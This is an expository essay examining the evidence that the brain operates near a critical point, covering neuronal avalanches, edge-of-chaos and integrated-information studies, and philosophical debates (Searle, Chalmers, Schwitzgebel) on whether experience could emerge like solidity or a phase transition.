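At σ = 0.9, avalanches of more than a few hundred neurons almost never happen. At σ = 1.1, about a third of avalanches never stop. At σ = 1, avalanches have no typical size, and the probability that one reaches at least a given size falls about threefold each time that size increases tenfold. The probability of an avalanche of exactly S neurons falls as S^(−3/2), and the probability that it lasts exactly T steps falls as T^(−2).

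In this model, the modeler sets σ by hand. A brain would have to adjust σ itself, as *Neuronal avalanche dynamics indicates different universality classes in neuronal cultures* points out. Synapses could in principle keep σ near 1 by weakening when activity is high and recovering when it is low.

### The recordings of 2003

In *Neuronal Avalanches in Neocortical Circuits*, Beggs and Plenz (2003) reported the first evidence, from voltage recordings in slices of rat cortex, some freshly cut and some grown in culture. According to *Subsampled Directed-Percolation Models Explain Scaling Relations Experimentally Observed in the Brain*, they measured an avalanche's size as the number of large voltage deflections between two silences, and its duration as the number of consecutive time bins it covered. The sizes followed a power law with an exponent close to 3/2. Beggs and Plenz suggested an exponent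 of 2 for the durations and estimated σ at 1. All three values match the branching process at its critical point.

However, the match depends partly on the width of the time bins. Suppose electrodes register deflections at 1, 2, 5, 6, 7 and 12 milliseconds. One-millisecond bins give three avalanches, of sizes 2, 3 and 1. With four-millisecond bins, no bin is empty, so the same data give one avalanche of size 6. *Neuronal Avalanches Differ from Wakefulness to Deep Sleep*, which analysed recordings from electrodes deep in human brains, reports that the size exponent fell from about 3.1 to about 1.3 as the bins widened. The distribution looked like a power law over a more than hundredfold range of bin widths, which the paper presents as a sign of near-critical activity. But if the exponent can vary from 1.3 to 3.1 with bin width, finding 3/2 at one width is weak evidence for a branching process.

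There is better evidence that the avalanches reflect some kind of cooperation between neurons. *Statistical Analyses Support Power Law Distributions Found in Neuronal Avalanches* reports that drugs that disturb communication between neurons quickly destroy the power law, as does shuffling the recorded events in time or space. The largest avalanches also grow with the size of the recorded system, as expected from finite-size rounding.

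### Power laws without a critical point

Comparing recordings with shuffled data rules out independent firing, but shuffling also removes the effect of any shared influence. Neurons may therefore fire together because something drives them all rather than because they trigger one another.

Destexhe and Touboul (2021), in *Is There Sufficient Evidence for Criticality in Cortical Systems?*, tested this with simulations. They were responding to Fontenele and colleagues, who in 2019 had found the same signs of criticality in freely moving and anaesthetized mammals, in reptile nerve tissue and in cultured slices of rat cortex. The 2019 study had no non-critical control, so Destexhe and Touboul ran its analysis on two non-critical systems. One was a standard network of excitatory and inhibitory neurons, set away from any critical point. In the other, the neurons fired independently at a shared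 rate that drifted at random. No neuron in this second system triggers another, so σ is zero.

Both systems passed. All 32,000 of the simulated distributions fitted a power law better than the log-normal curve that Fontenele and colleagues had used as the alternative. For many choices of where to cut off the data, the exponents also satisfied a relation that neuroscientists had treated as a stricter test:

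(duration exponent − 1)/(size exponent − 1) = γ

The average size of avalanches with duration T grows as T^γ. For the critical branching process, γ = (2 − 1)/(1.5 − 1) = 2, and its avalanches do grow as T².

The relation between the avalanche exponents can be derived without assuming a critical point. If size grows with duration T as T^γ, then avalanches longer than T are roughly the same ones as avalanches larger than T^γ, so the two groups must be about equally common. Setting their probabilities equal gives the relation. *A Critical Assessment of the Brain Criticality Hypothesis* (2026) makes the same objection, that the relation holds for any scale-invariant system, whatever mechanism produces the power laws.

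Destexhe and Touboul add that their two systems would fail the relation in the thermodynamic limit if one looked only at the largest avalanches. Experimenters can rarely do this. Fontenele and colleagues sometimes cut off their data at durations of only 15 to 25 bins, and many curves resemble a power law over such a short range. The simulations therefore show that an important part of the evidence would look the same in a non-critical brain, but they do not show that the brain is non-critical.

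### Hengen and Shew's synthesis

Keith Hengen and Woodrow Shew gave the most ambitious defence of the hypothesis in 2025. Their review, *Is criticality a unified set-point of brain function?*, analyses 143 datasets published between 2003 and 2024 and concludes that the long controversy came from "a simple methodological choice" unrelated to the brain's activity. The width of the time bins shows how much such a choice can matter. Consistent reanalysis can explain why laboratories disagreed, but it does not remove the objection from shared input, because Destexhe and Touboul's non-critical systems appeared critical under the usual analysis.

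Hengen and Shew also answer an older complaint, that living tissue is too variable to stay at an exact critical point. Shew told Paul Middlebrooks in *Keith Hengen and Woodrow Shew explore criticality and cognition* (2025) that thousands of parameters control a real brain, and that critical states fill "a large volume" of the space of possible settings. The branching process supports this only in part. Its σ is the number of targets times the probability of exciting each one, so ten targets at 10%, twenty at 5% and a hundred at 1% all give the critical value, σ = 1. But these combinations form a thin line on a graph of the two quantities, and a small change in either one alone still makes the process non-critical.

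Shew's other argument is stronger. The benefits that theorists attribute to criticality, such as responding to a wide range of signal strengths, fade gradually with distance from the critical point. In the branching process, the average avalanche contains 1/(1 − σ) neurons, which is 10 at σ = 0.9, 100 at 0.99 and 1,000 at 0.999. A brain at 0.99 would have many of the properties of a critical one. Differences between brain regions may further widen the range of conditions that produce near-critical behavior. In the whole-brain simulations in *Optimal Griffiths Phase in Heterogeneous Human Brain Networks* (2025), identical regions produced power-law avalanches only at intermediate excitability, while varied regions produced them over a broader range. The paper describes its cut-off for what counted as a power law as ad hoc.

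The more loosely "near" is defined, the harder the hypothesis is to refute. Hengen points out that any state has some distance from criticality, just as any place on the globe has some distance from New York, so the interesting claims are about which states are closer. He says that when a rat presses a lever for the 25,000th time, its brain activity is rigid and far from critical, and that the activity returns toward criticality when the rat walks away. He compares the lever press to a basketball player taking a practised shot.

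This prediction is about flexible thinking, and it fits Hengen's description of criticality as the brain's "optimal computational state" in WashU's *A unified theory of the mind*. But it makes consciousness harder to explain by criticality. The player stays conscious during the shot, so by Hengen's account a brain can move well away from criticality while the person is wide awake.

### Werner's theory of levels

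Werner's proposal that subjectivity arises in phase transitions relied on the renormalization group as well as on critical points. His earlier essay, *On Critical State Transitions between different levels in Neural Systems* (Werner 2008), starts from the fact that the nervous system works on very different scales, from single ion channels to groups of neurons spread over centimetres. He suggests that each level passes a simplified, coarse-grained version of itself to the next one up, and that new objects and laws appear at each step. That essay does not cover how mental states arise, but his 2011 paper identifies subjectivity with one of these levels. On this view, our experience is our access to a level of physical reality that a lower-level description leaves out. He meant this as an alternative both to Chalmers's dualism and to reducing experience to the biology of neurons.

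Coarse-graining and phase transitions are different processes, though the theory treats them as one. Coarse-graining changes only the description of a system. The magnet's coupling went from 0.42 to 0.383 after one round of the renormalization group, but its temperature stayed the same. A phase transition is a change in the magnet itself, caused by heating or cooling it. Every system has coarser and finer descriptions at every temperature, so the existence of levels in the brain gives no reason to expect a transition between them.

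Werner also has no rule for deciding which level is the subjective one. A gas has a level at which pressure and density are the right variables, and nobody supposes that the gas experiences it. He asks whether neural systems belong to a universality class and, if so, which one. To show that the question makes sense, he cites work by Dante Chialvo and colleagues, who found that maps of correlated activity in human brain scans resembled those of an Ising model at its critical point. *Hierarchical organization of critical brain dynamics* (2026) continues in this direction by extracting coarse-graining exponents from recordings of individual animals. None of these measurements concerns experience, and Briguglio and colleagues' independent place cells give reason for caution about what such exponents can establish.

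### Testing for the edge of chaos

The most direct work on consciousness concerns a different critical point. In *Consciousness is supported by near-critical slow cortical electrodynamics* (2022), Toker, Pappas and colleagues argue that power laws cannot show which transition a brain is near, since they appear at many kinds of transition and sometimes without one, so they looked for the edge of chaos instead.

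In a chaotic system, small differences grow exponentially. If two copies of a system start out almost identical, the gap between them is multiplied by e^(λt) after t seconds, where λ is the Lyapunov exponent. The edge of chaos is at λ = 0. With λ at 0.5 per second, the gap grows twelvefold in five seconds, and with λ at −0.5, it shrinks to 8% of its original size.

Nobody can restart a brain from almost the same state, so Toker and colleagues needed a test that works on a single recording. Their test scores activity from 0 (periodic) to 1 (chaotic). They first tried it on simulations with a later version of the mean-field cortex model by Steyn-Ross and colleagues, where λ can be calculated, and the score's correlation with λ was 0.84. They also measured how hard each signal is to compress, which they call information richness and which is low for a signal that alternates regularly.

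The model predicted that complexity would be highest near the edge of chaos. It placed waking slightly on the chaotic side of that edge, anaesthesia far into chaos, and seizures on the periodic side. The recordings, all of slow activity below about 6 Hz, matched these predictions.

| State | Subjects | Chaos score compared with waking | Complexity compared with waking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anaesthesia | 3 epilepsy patients, 2 macaques | higher | lower |
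| Generalized seizure | 3 epilepsy patients | lower | lower |
| LSD | 16 volunteers | slightly lower than on placebo | higher |

The LSD result is the most persuasive because it is the least obvious. If waking activity lies on the chaotic side of the critical point, a drug that makes it richer should also make it less chaotic, and LSD did. Volunteers whose chaos scores fell furthest also tended to rate the experience as more intense, with a correlation of 0.55. Few studies of criticality try to link their measure to reported experience in this way. The researchers also checked that an increase in slow waves did not explain the differences between states. But the results were less consistent when they used one fixed frequency cut-off for everyone instead of fitting it to each recording.

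Toker and colleagues then turned the score into a possible clinical index, which is high when activity is near a chosen point on the scale from periodic to chaotic. They tried 19 such points on 12 subjects: four people recovering consciousness after brain injuries, the five anaesthesia subjects (two of them macaques) and the three seizure patients. Only the index set at 0.85 separated conscious from unconscious states after correction for multiple tests. It rose in all four brain-injury patients as they recovered, but their data had helped determine the setting, so the result needs repeating in new patients. The researchers also note that their bedside criterion cannot distinguish unconscious patients from conscious patients who are unable to respond.

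Two further points limit what the study shows about phases. Complexity in this sense is not information about anything, and it is highest for pure noise. Chaos also does not need many parts, since the single-variable equation x → rx(1 − x) becomes chaotic when r rises past about 3.57. Theorists know of large random networks in which chaos begins collectively, but the test cannot distinguish such a network from a system with a few variables. So by the standard applied to anaesthesia, the edge of chaos is a boundary between kinds of dynamics, and calling it a phase transition would require evidence that it sharpens as the number of neurons increases.

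### Conflicting evidence from other recordings

"Criticality" means several things in this literature. *Why Brain Criticality Is Clinically Relevant* lists the limit of stability for avalanches, the edge of chaos and the boundary between synchronous and asynchronous firing, and says it is still unclear how they are connected. Evidence for one does not automatically support the others.

The avalanche studies disagree about whether the waking brain sits near a critical point. *Irregular spiking of pyramidal neurons organizes as scale-invariant neuronal avalanches* found that as rats woke from anaesthesia, the firing of neurons in their upper cortex became organized into avalanches without a typical size. Fontenele's colleagues Mauro Copelli and Pedro Carelli placed the critical point between synchronous and asynchronous firing, and anaesthetized rats came near it. Nautilus' *Do Brains Operate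 at a Tipping Point?* reports that recorded mice spent most of their time away from that point, with their neurons firing asynchronously. Copelli and Carelli accept that this is a challenge, but say that they cannot interpret the mouse data conclusively without running the experiment on awake animals themselves, and that poor sleep might have shifted the mice's brain activity. If the finding holds, being near that critical point is not a mark of consciousness. Avalanches in cultured slices raise the same doubt that hysteresis in slices did.

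Studies since 2022 have moved on to the thalamus. Toker, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Criticality supports cross-frequency cortical-thalamic information transfer during conscious states*, recorded from the thalamus and the cortex. According to the review *Advances in local field potential research in prolonged disorders of consciousness*, they found that activity in both regions was near the edge of chaos during waking, and that closeness to the edge predicted how much information passed between them. The review calls this the most direct evidence so far linking criticality in this circuit to consciousness, but says that nobody has yet made this measurement in the thalamus of patients with prolonged disorders of consciousness. It cites instead a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues, in which patients with moderately stable slow rhythms in the central thalamus were more likely to recover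 than those with very stable or very irregular ones. *From structure to experience* likewise reports evidence that consciousness fades on both sides of the critical regime, but notes that few studies have examined movement towards the critical point.

### Integrated information

Integrated information theory, one of the two theories that Ferrante and colleagues tested, assigns a number, Φ (phi), to the level of consciousness. In Werner's summary, the theory starts from how much a system's present state narrows down its possible previous states, and Φ is the part of this that exceeds what the components do separately. If two units each copy their own last state, each one's present state fixes its own past. That gives one bit per unit and two bits in all, so the whole adds nothing and Φ is zero. If each unit instead copies the other, the state of the pair still fixes its past, giving two bits,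 but neither unit's state alone narrows down its own past, so Φ is two bits.

The theory postulates that this quantity is identical to consciousness, and does not derive experience from it. Calculating Φ exactly means comparing the system with every way of cutting it into parts, which is possible only for very small systems. Twenty units can be divided into two groups in 524,287 ways, and 300 units in about 10⁹⁰. Werner also reports an objection by Adam Barrett and Anil Seth, who prefer to measure the information a system integrates as it runs, whereas the original theory measures its capacity to integrate information.

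Whether integrated information (Φ) is largest at a critical point is important to the critical brain hypothesis. *Differential effects of propofol and ketamine on critical brain dynamics* cites earlier work in which the ability to integrate information peaked near the critical zone. In 2019 Miguel Aguilera studied the question in an Ising model where every spin influences every other and all spins update at once, which let him follow Φ as the system grew. He found that Φ as originally defined in the third version of integrated information theory does not track the phase transition properly, but that it does after some of the definitions are changed. One disputed choice is which past states to treat as possible.

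A simpler quantity, the information that the magnet's present state carries about its next one, shows why this choice matters. For a very large magnet above its critical temperature, with K = Tc/T, this information is ½ log₂(1 + K²) bits if every starting arrangement counts as equally likely, as the theory assumes. If starting arrangements are weighted by how often they actually occur, it is ½ log₂(1/(1 − K²)) bits. Single spins carry almost none of this information, so nearly all of it is in the state of the magnet as a whole.

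| T/Tc | All past states equally likely | Past states as they occur |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.16 bits | 0.21 bits |
| 1.1 | 0.43 bits | 1.26 bits |
| 1.01 | 0.49 bits | 2.83 bits |
| 1 | 0.50 bits | no upper limit as the magnet grows |

Under the first assumption, nothing special happens at the critical temperature, because random arrangements of spins are nearly always unmagnetized and the calculation leaves out the large fluctuations of a critical magnet. Under the second, those fluctuations dominate the calculation. Whether integrated information peaks at criticality therefore depends partly on how it is defined, so a peak cannot be independent evidence that criticality produces consciousness. Another problem with the second definition is that it gives a magnet of 10²⁰ spins about 16 bits at its critical temperature and under 3 bits when it is 1% hotter, although there is no reason to think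 that the magnet experiences anything at either temperature.

### A phase diagram of awareness

*Beyond Integration*, a preprint of April 2026, takes the physics most literally. It uses the Landau–Ginzburg method, which identifies phases as minima of the free energy. Its two order parameters are global integration, Φ, and the dimensionality of brain activity, D, measured by the participation ratio. To compute this ratio, one breaks the correlated activity of many recording sites into independent patterns, then divides the square of their total strength by the sum of their squared strengths. Ten equally strong patterns give a D of 10. If one pattern has 91% of the strength and nine have 1% each, D is about 1.2.

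The preprint proposes that a brain can be highly integrated but repetitive, with high Φ and low D. In this state, which it calls Δ, mental functions work together but there is no experience. It calls Δ a thermodynamic phase, as opposed to a point on a continuum, and makes three predictions:

- D follows a power law in the distance of Φ from a critical value, with an exponent ν that experimenters can measure.
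- The rate at which D changes with Φ diverges at the threshold of consciousness, which researchers could check by stimulating the brain and recording its EEG response.
- Minimally conscious patients and patients in a vegetative state occupy different regions of the diagram, with the minimally conscious ones in state Δ.

The first two predictions are closely related. If D varies as |Φ − Φc|^ν, its rate of change varies as |Φ − Φc|^(ν − 1), which diverges if ν is less than 1 and not otherwise. In a finite brain the rate could only rise to a peak, so the test is whether that peak gets higher and narrower in larger systems. D is also an unusual order parameter. It is a participation ratio, which is never less than 1, so it cannot vanish in one phase, and the preprint's summary names no symmetry that breaks when D grows.

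The third prediction is the most distinctive and the most troubling. Doctors diagnose a minimally conscious state when a patient shows small but definite signs of awareness, such as following an object with their eyes or sometimes obeying a command. The preprint puts these patients in the phase it defines as having no experience. EEG could show that their Φ and D differ from those of vegetative patients, but it could not show that they feel nothing, because the theory builds the absence of experience into its definition of Δ. A doctor who acted on this prediction would treat people who may well be able to suffer as if they could not. The summary reports no measurements for any of the three predictions.

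## Whether experience could arise the way solidity does

The studies of brains and networks measured activity, behaviour or reports, and researchers had to assume a link between those measurements and experience. If experience is to neurons what solidity is to molecules, someone who understood the neurons well enough could work out the link instead of assuming it. Searle made this comparison in *Intentionality* (1983) and again in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992).

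According to Searle, brain processes cause consciousness, and consciousness is a state of the brain, not "like some fluid squirted out by the brain." In the same sense, the behaviour of water molecules makes water liquid, and the liquidity is not a second substance alongside the water. As *Non-Reductive and Non-Eliminative Physicalism?* notes, he distinguishes two kinds of causal explanation for large-scale events. A pan of water boils because someone lit the stove, and it also boils because its molecules are moving fast enough to escape as vapour. Searle thinks neurons cause consciousness the way the molecules cause the boiling. He considers this a simple answer to the philosophical question of how mind and brain are related, but admits that the scientific question of how neurons do it is much harder.

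### How solidity follows from the atoms

For solidity, physicists can answer the scientific question too. Unlike a liquid at rest, a solid resists being pulled out of shape. Physicists can model an iron bar as a cubic lattice of atoms a distance a apart, joined by bonds that act as springs of stiffness k. Suppose the ends of the bar are pulled with a force P per unit area. Each column of atoms running along the bar takes up an area a², so it carries a force Pa². This stretches each bond by Pa²/k, which is a fraction Pa/k of its length. Dividing P by this fraction gives the bar's stiffness, k/a.

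Atoms in iron are about 0.25 nanometres apart, and a bond has a stiffness of roughly 50 newtons per metre. Dividing the stiffness by the spacing gives 2 × 10¹¹ newtons per square metre, and the measured value is about 2.1 × 10¹¹. A one-metre bar with a cross-section of one square centimetre should therefore stretch by about 0.05 millimetres when a 100-kilogram weight hangs from it. Real iron has a more complicated pattern of bonds, so the close match is partly luck. Diagonal bonds resist sideways forces in a similar way. In a liquid the molecules keep changing neighbours, so any strained arrangement soon relaxes and the resistance disappears.

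Being solid consists of responding to forces in this way, so someone who followed the calculation could not sensibly ask whether the bar was really solid.

Liquidity follows from molecules sliding around one another, but the philosopher Colin McGinn argues in *Searle on Mind and Brain* that neurons joined together make only larger pieces of brain tissue. He concludes that combining neurons will never produce thoughts and sensations, and that Searle has offered a placeholder instead of a theory. McGinn overstates the case against thoughts. Hopfield's network recalls a memory, which no single neuron in it can do, and physicists have derived the conditions under which it succeeds. But recall, like solidity, is something a system does, and McGinn's argument is much stronger for sensations.

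### Why a physical account may leave experience out

Chalmers has argued elsewhere that this difference is a matter of principle. His argument has three premises:

1. A physical account describes structure and behaviour, that is, how things are arranged and how they change.
2. From facts about structure and behaviour, one can deduce only further facts about structure and behaviour.
3. Facts about experience are not just facts about structure and behaviour.

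If all three premises are true, nobody could deduce the facts about experience from even a complete physical account. The iron bar illustrates the second premise, because the calculation began with the positions of atoms and the forces between them and ended with how far the bar stretches. The magnetization of a magnet and the overlap in Hopfield's network are facts of the same sort.

Most of the dispute is about the third premise. Besides the colour-blind scientist, Chalmers appeals to an imagined world that is physically identical to ours but contains no experience. Its people, whom philosophers call zombies, would talk about the taste of beer exactly as we do. Chalmers finds this description logically coherent. The corresponding description for solidity is contradictory, because if every atom and force in the iron bar were the same, the bar would stretch by the same 0.05 millimetres and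 could not flow like treacle.

He also thinks a being with unlimited powers of calculation could deduce chemistry, biology and economics from all the physical facts and all the facts about consciousness. This is why consciousness is his only clear case of strong emergence.

### The reply from identity

Many physicalists accept that nobody can deduce experience from neuroscience, but deny that the physical account leaves anything out. Their usual example is temperature. In a gas, temperature is the average kinetic energy of the molecules, apart from a constant factor. Nobody looks for a law connecting the two, just as nobody needs a law to explain why Mark Twain was always where Samuel Clemens was. Pain might likewise simply be a certain pattern of neural activity. The colour-blind scientist would then already know the fact that other people know by seeing red, and would lack only their way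 of thinking about it.

Physicists had reasons to identify temperature with molecular motion. When two gases mix, fast molecules on average lose energy to slow ones until both gases have the same average molecular energy, just as their temperatures even out. Faster molecules also push harder on the walls of a container, as a hotter gas does. Molecular motion does everything that temperature does. Only the sensation of warmth remains, and physicists set it aside as an effect on the nervous system. Saul Kripke pointed out in his 1970 lectures that we can't set aside the sensation of pain in this way, because the sensation is what we want to explain.

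In *Reduction and Emergence in the Physical Sciences*, the philosopher of physics Don Howard (2003) describes a complication that supports the identity reply. He accepts that physicists can define temperature through kinetic energy, but denies that they have derived thermodynamics from mechanics. Under the second law, the entropy of a closed system out of equilibrium always rises. Ludwig Boltzmann showed only that a rise is highly likely. Even for this he needed the ergodic hypothesis, that an isolated system will eventually pass through every arrangement its energy allows, which physicists can derive from mechanics only in special cases. So scientists can be confident of an identity before they can deduce all of the higher-level theory. The gap here, however, concerns how gases behave over long times, and leaves no doubt that a gas of fast molecules is hot.

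If pain is a pattern of neural activity, it could be impossible to deduce from physics and still need no new laws, so failing to deduce it would not show that physics leaves anything out. But Searle's comparison with solidity was attractive because we can calculate why iron is solid, and the reply gives up that advantage. We would have to accept that pain is neural activity because the two always occur together and identity is the simplest account of that. The reasoning also doesn't require many parts or a phase transition, since a pattern in a dozen neurons could be identical with an experience just as well as a collective state of billions.

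### Illusionism

Illusionists, such as the philosopher Keith Frankish, reject Chalmers's third premise. They hold that experience, as philosophers usually describe it, does not exist. On their view, brain processes lead people to judge that they have private, indescribable feelings, and a science of the mind has to explain those judgments and everything else people say and do. These are matters of behaviour, like the stretching of the bar, so the comparison with solidity works again. The colour-blind scientist could in principle deduce why someone looking at a tomato insists that no description captures its colour.

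The obvious objection is that we seem to know from our own case that experience exists. According to a review of Michael Tye's *Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness*, Tye thinks that biologists could give up the vital force without absurdity, but that it would be absurd to conclude that nobody has ever felt anything. The reviewer answers that we might keep experience and give up only the assumption that it involves an extra non-physical ingredient. This position is milder than illusionism, and it leaves open whether experience without that ingredient is a matter of behaviour alone.

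Illusionism replaces a task that Chalmers considers impossible with the unfinished task of deriving judgments, such as the judgment that red looks a particular way, from the activity of neurons. Phase transitions might well contribute, since an ignition in the global workspace would help explain why people can report one faint sound and not another. Anyone who uses the physics this way has to accept that it explains reports and judgments, and that there is nothing further to explain.

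### Autonomy and Searle's own position

Higher-level explanations can be independent of lower-level ones without any mystery. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes emergence as a combination of dependence and autonomy, which places it between extreme dualism and reductionism. Howard thinks condensed matter physics has some explanatory autonomy, although the microscopic state of a superconductor fixes all its properties. Similarly, a doctor can explain a patient's limp by the pain in her knee without mentioning neurons. Psychology could have its own concepts and laws even if every fact it describes followed from physics.

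But the doctor has used pain to explain something else. If psychology is autonomous, that would justify talking about experiences without first reducing them to physics, but it would not explain how a brain comes to have them.

Searle goes beyond autonomy and calls consciousness irreducible because it has a "first-person ontology", meaning that a pain exists only when someone feels it, whereas mountains and molecules would exist even if nothing were alive. He adds that an objective science of pain is still possible, since a patient's pain can be a fact that any competent observer could establish. He rejects dualism for splitting the world in two and materialism for denying subjective experience, and calls his own view biological naturalism.

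Solidity, however, exists in the same way as a mountain. Its emergence is "utterly harmless" because physicists can derive it from facts about molecules, and Searle says that no one can reduce consciousness to such facts. His comparison therefore supports only the conclusion that consciousness can depend entirely on the brain without being a separate substance. To say that experience emerges as solidity does, he would have to stop treating experience as irreducible, as illusionists do.

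### A law that ties experience to a critical point

Suppose neuroscientists found a collective variable of the brain, comparable to magnetization, that exceeded 0.4 when, and only when, people later reported an experience. Suppose this held for waking, dreaming, anaesthesia and brain injury. Doctors could then use the variable, with some risk of error, to judge whether a patient who cannot move or speak is conscious.

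Searle says that to reach such a law, scientists would first find the brain events that go with consciousness, then produce and remove those events to test whether they cause it, and finally look for general laws. He compares the present state of the field with Ignaz Semmelweis's work in Vienna in the 1840s. Women in Semmelweis's hospital died of puerperal fever more often than women who gave birth at home, and the rate was especially high among those examined by medical students who had come straight from the autopsy room. When he made the students wash their hands in chlorinated lime, deaths fell sharply. He had found a reliable rule before germ theory could explain it.

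A threshold law for experience would be a rule of this kind. The physics of collective behaviour could explain why the variable rises past 0.4 when it does, as the mean-field equation explains when a magnet becomes magnetized. It would not explain why there is any experience above 0.4. Semmelweis's rule was eventually explained because a fatal fever is a series of changes in the body that bacteria cause. Whether a threshold law could ever be explained depends on Chalmers's third premise. If he is right, the law would be as basic as the laws of electromagnetism. Searle would keep looking for an explanation, because he thinks brains cause experience and so must do it somehow.

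Such a law would also be hard to identify. Chalmers distinguishes emergent qualities, which are new properties, from emergent behaviour, in which the whole makes its parts do things that their own laws would not predict. Suppose experience is a new quality with no effect on neurons, and compare a law that sets the threshold at 0.4 with one that sets it at 0.3. A brain at 0.35 would have experience under one law but not the other. But its neurons would do the same things under both, so the person would say the same words, the electrodes would record the same signals, and no experiment could show which law is true.

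If experience did affect neurons, their behaviour near the threshold should depart from ordinary physics, and an experiment could detect this. Chalmers sees nothing incoherent in such effects but knows of no clear example. He thinks quantum measurement is the most likely place to find one. The models of anaesthesia and sleep produce their thresholds from ordinary interactions among neurons, without any such effect.

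### The argument that experience is sharp

Finite-size rounding means that no brain can have a perfectly sharp phase transition, but several philosophers believe that experience has a perfectly sharp boundary. *The Negative Semantic Argument* grants that a patient can be only partly awake as an anaesthetic takes effect, but holds that it is still definitely like something to be partly awake. In *Vagueness and Zombies*, Simon (2016) compares consciousness to a light, which can be bright or dim but is on if it shines at all.

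A man who is 5 feet 10 inches is a borderline case of "tall" in some contexts, and anyone who understands the word can see why from his height. Simon holds that every borderline case has a description that shows in this way why it is borderline, and he argues that no description does this for consciousness. A physical description fails because anyone who can conceive of zombies can conceive of a creature that fits it and has no experience at all. A description that mentions an experience, however faint, fails because any creature that fits it is conscious. He concludes that consciousness has no borderline cases.

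Simon presents his argument as conditional on zombies being conceivable. If experience emerged as solidity does, someone who fully understood the brain could not conceive of a zombie, just as they could not conceive of an iron bar with all its bonds in place and no stiffness. Simon's argument therefore cannot be used to test Searle's comparison, since it assumes that the comparison fails. Michael Antony's *Are our concepts conscious state and conscious creature vague?* (2008) does not rely on zombies. Antony sets out four conditions for conceiving of a borderline case of anything, and argues that the concept of a conscious state cannot meet them all. But his argument is about our concepts, which may be a poor guide to the brain.

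Tye, who earlier defended borderline cases of experience, now accepts that experience is sharp and sees that this creates a paradox. The review of *Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness* explains that every physical candidate for the basis of consciousness, such as activity in a global workspace, comes in degrees, so any exact cut-off would be arbitrary. Tye proposes that the most basic particles already have a simple, contentless form of consciousness, and that a whole brain state acquires it when the state represents something and is "poised" to guide action. Rocks have no such states, so on this view they have no experience of their own.

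The reviewer objects that being poised is also a matter of degree, as Tye admits, so the proposal still has to draw an arbitrary line. This objection seems decisive against this version of the proposal. If consciousness is in every particle, we no longer need to ask where it begins in nature, but we still need to ask when a brain has it.

### Schwitzgebel's case for borderline experience

Schwitzgebel (2023) argues in *Borderline consciousness* that there must be states in which experience is neither definitely present nor definitely absent. Either nothing is conscious, or everything is, or there is a sharp line between conscious and unconscious systems, or the boundary is vague. He sets aside the first two and argues mainly against the sharp line. Capacities for learning, sharing information and representing oneself vary almost continuously across animals and as a child grows, and he finds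 no natural place on these scales to draw a line.

One of his targets is what he calls the Perfectly Sharp Phase Transition View, on which consciousness starts as suddenly as water freezes. He points out that water does not freeze instantly, and that many things change together when it does. For example, people can then cut it into blocks or rest a coin on it. If consciousness began this way, many mental abilities should change abruptly along with it. Waking up does involve many fast changes, but people also dream, sometimes outside REM sleep, and some are apparently conscious under general anaesthesia, so no single rapid change separates all conscious states from all unconscious ones.

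Someone could reply that experience switches on sharply while little else changes. Schwitzgebel thinks this would make experience almost irrelevant to what people think and do, and disconnect it from all the evidence scientists use to detect it. His argument is compatible with Sergent and colleagues' finding that brain responses to faint sounds fall into two levels, because transitions can usually be sudden and still pass through borderline states. In *Disunity and Indeterminacy in Artificial Consciousness*, he suggests that a workspace could have "half-ignitions", which spread information to only some parts of a system.

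He also considers a less drastic kind of sharp boundary, the Luminous Penny View. Having one penny differs from having none, but only trivially in practice, and the first experience in evolution might have been similarly tiny. He objects that animals do not seem to fit this view. A lizard has complex vision, so if it is conscious at all, it probably experiences much more than a single grey dot. The same reasoning applies to ants and snails, and leads towards the view that nearly everything is conscious.

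Most people find borderline experience impossible to imagine. Schwitzgebel replies that they are trying to imagine what it would be like, when by definition it is not definitely like anything. He compares them to someone who looks for borderline baldness through a filter that shows only people who are definitely bald. This reply answers an objection but gives no evidence that borderline experience exists. His conclusion still depends on the assumption that experience has a physical or functional basis that comes in degrees, and he acknowledges that a philosopher who is sure experience has no borderline cases could reject that assumption instead.

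### What happens in a very large system

Even a transition that involved every neuron in a human brain would not be sharp enough for someone who denies any borderline state.

The illustrative cortex equation shows this for a sudden jump. It is a mean-field equation, so it has no finite-size rounding. At a drug level of 1.4, the active state has an activity of 0.82. When the drug level rises to 1.5, that state disappears, and each round of feedback lowers the activity further.

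| Rounds after the drug rises | Activity |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 0.56 |
| 12 | 0.33 |
| 14 | 0.08 |
| 16 | 0.04 |

Adding neurons does not remove the intermediate values of activity. A defender of sharp experience might want a natural dividing line among them, but the equation has one only at drug levels below the fold. At a level of 1.0, for example, an unstable state at an activity of 0.5 separates cortices that climb back to the active state from those that sink to the quiet one. The unstable state and the active state disappear together at the fold, so the cortex crosses no dividing line as it falls.

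Continuous transitions seem better suited to a luminous penny, because the magnetization of an infinite magnet is exactly zero above the critical temperature and tiny just below it. But the magnetization of a finite magnet is hardly ever exactly zero. At high temperatures, 10¹¹ independent spins typically have a net magnetization of a few millionths of the maximum, in one direction or the other. If experience needed only a nonzero value, a brain in the state corresponding to the hot magnet would already have some experience.

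The crossing also takes time. Suppose a drug carries a mean-field brain past a critical point at 10% a minute, and each round of feedback takes 10 milliseconds. With 10¹¹ neurons, the rounded region is only about 3 millionths wide, so the drug would cross it in about 2 milliseconds. But the brain can't keep up, because it responds more slowly near the critical point, an effect called critical slowing down. A disturbance takes about a second to fade at 1% from the critical point and about ten seconds at 0.1%. Within roughly 0.4% on either side, the drug changes the brain faster than it can settle. This lasts about five seconds in total.

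If experience has no borderline cases, its onset does not match a physical transition, even in a system of unlimited size. A law could still set an exact cut-off on a quantity that changes smoothly, but the transition would not explain the cut-off. If Schwitzgebel is right that experience does have borderline cases, the mismatch disappears, and the brevity of the crossing would help explain why people rarely notice them. That makes the comparison with phases possible but is not evidence for it, since baldness also has borderline cases and involves no phase transition.

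### Howard's warning about extrapolation

Howard gave his 2003 talk partly to warn people who wanted to apply lessons from condensed matter physics to life, the mind and the soul. He recalled that academics had been enthusiastic in turn about complementarity in quantum theory, catastrophe theory, fractals, cellular automata and complexity. Ideas on this list can still be useful. For example, the fold that Li and colleagues fitted to people falling asleep is the simplest case in catastrophe theory, and it may describe the switch from waking to sleep well. But systems that follow the same equation can have very different mechanisms.

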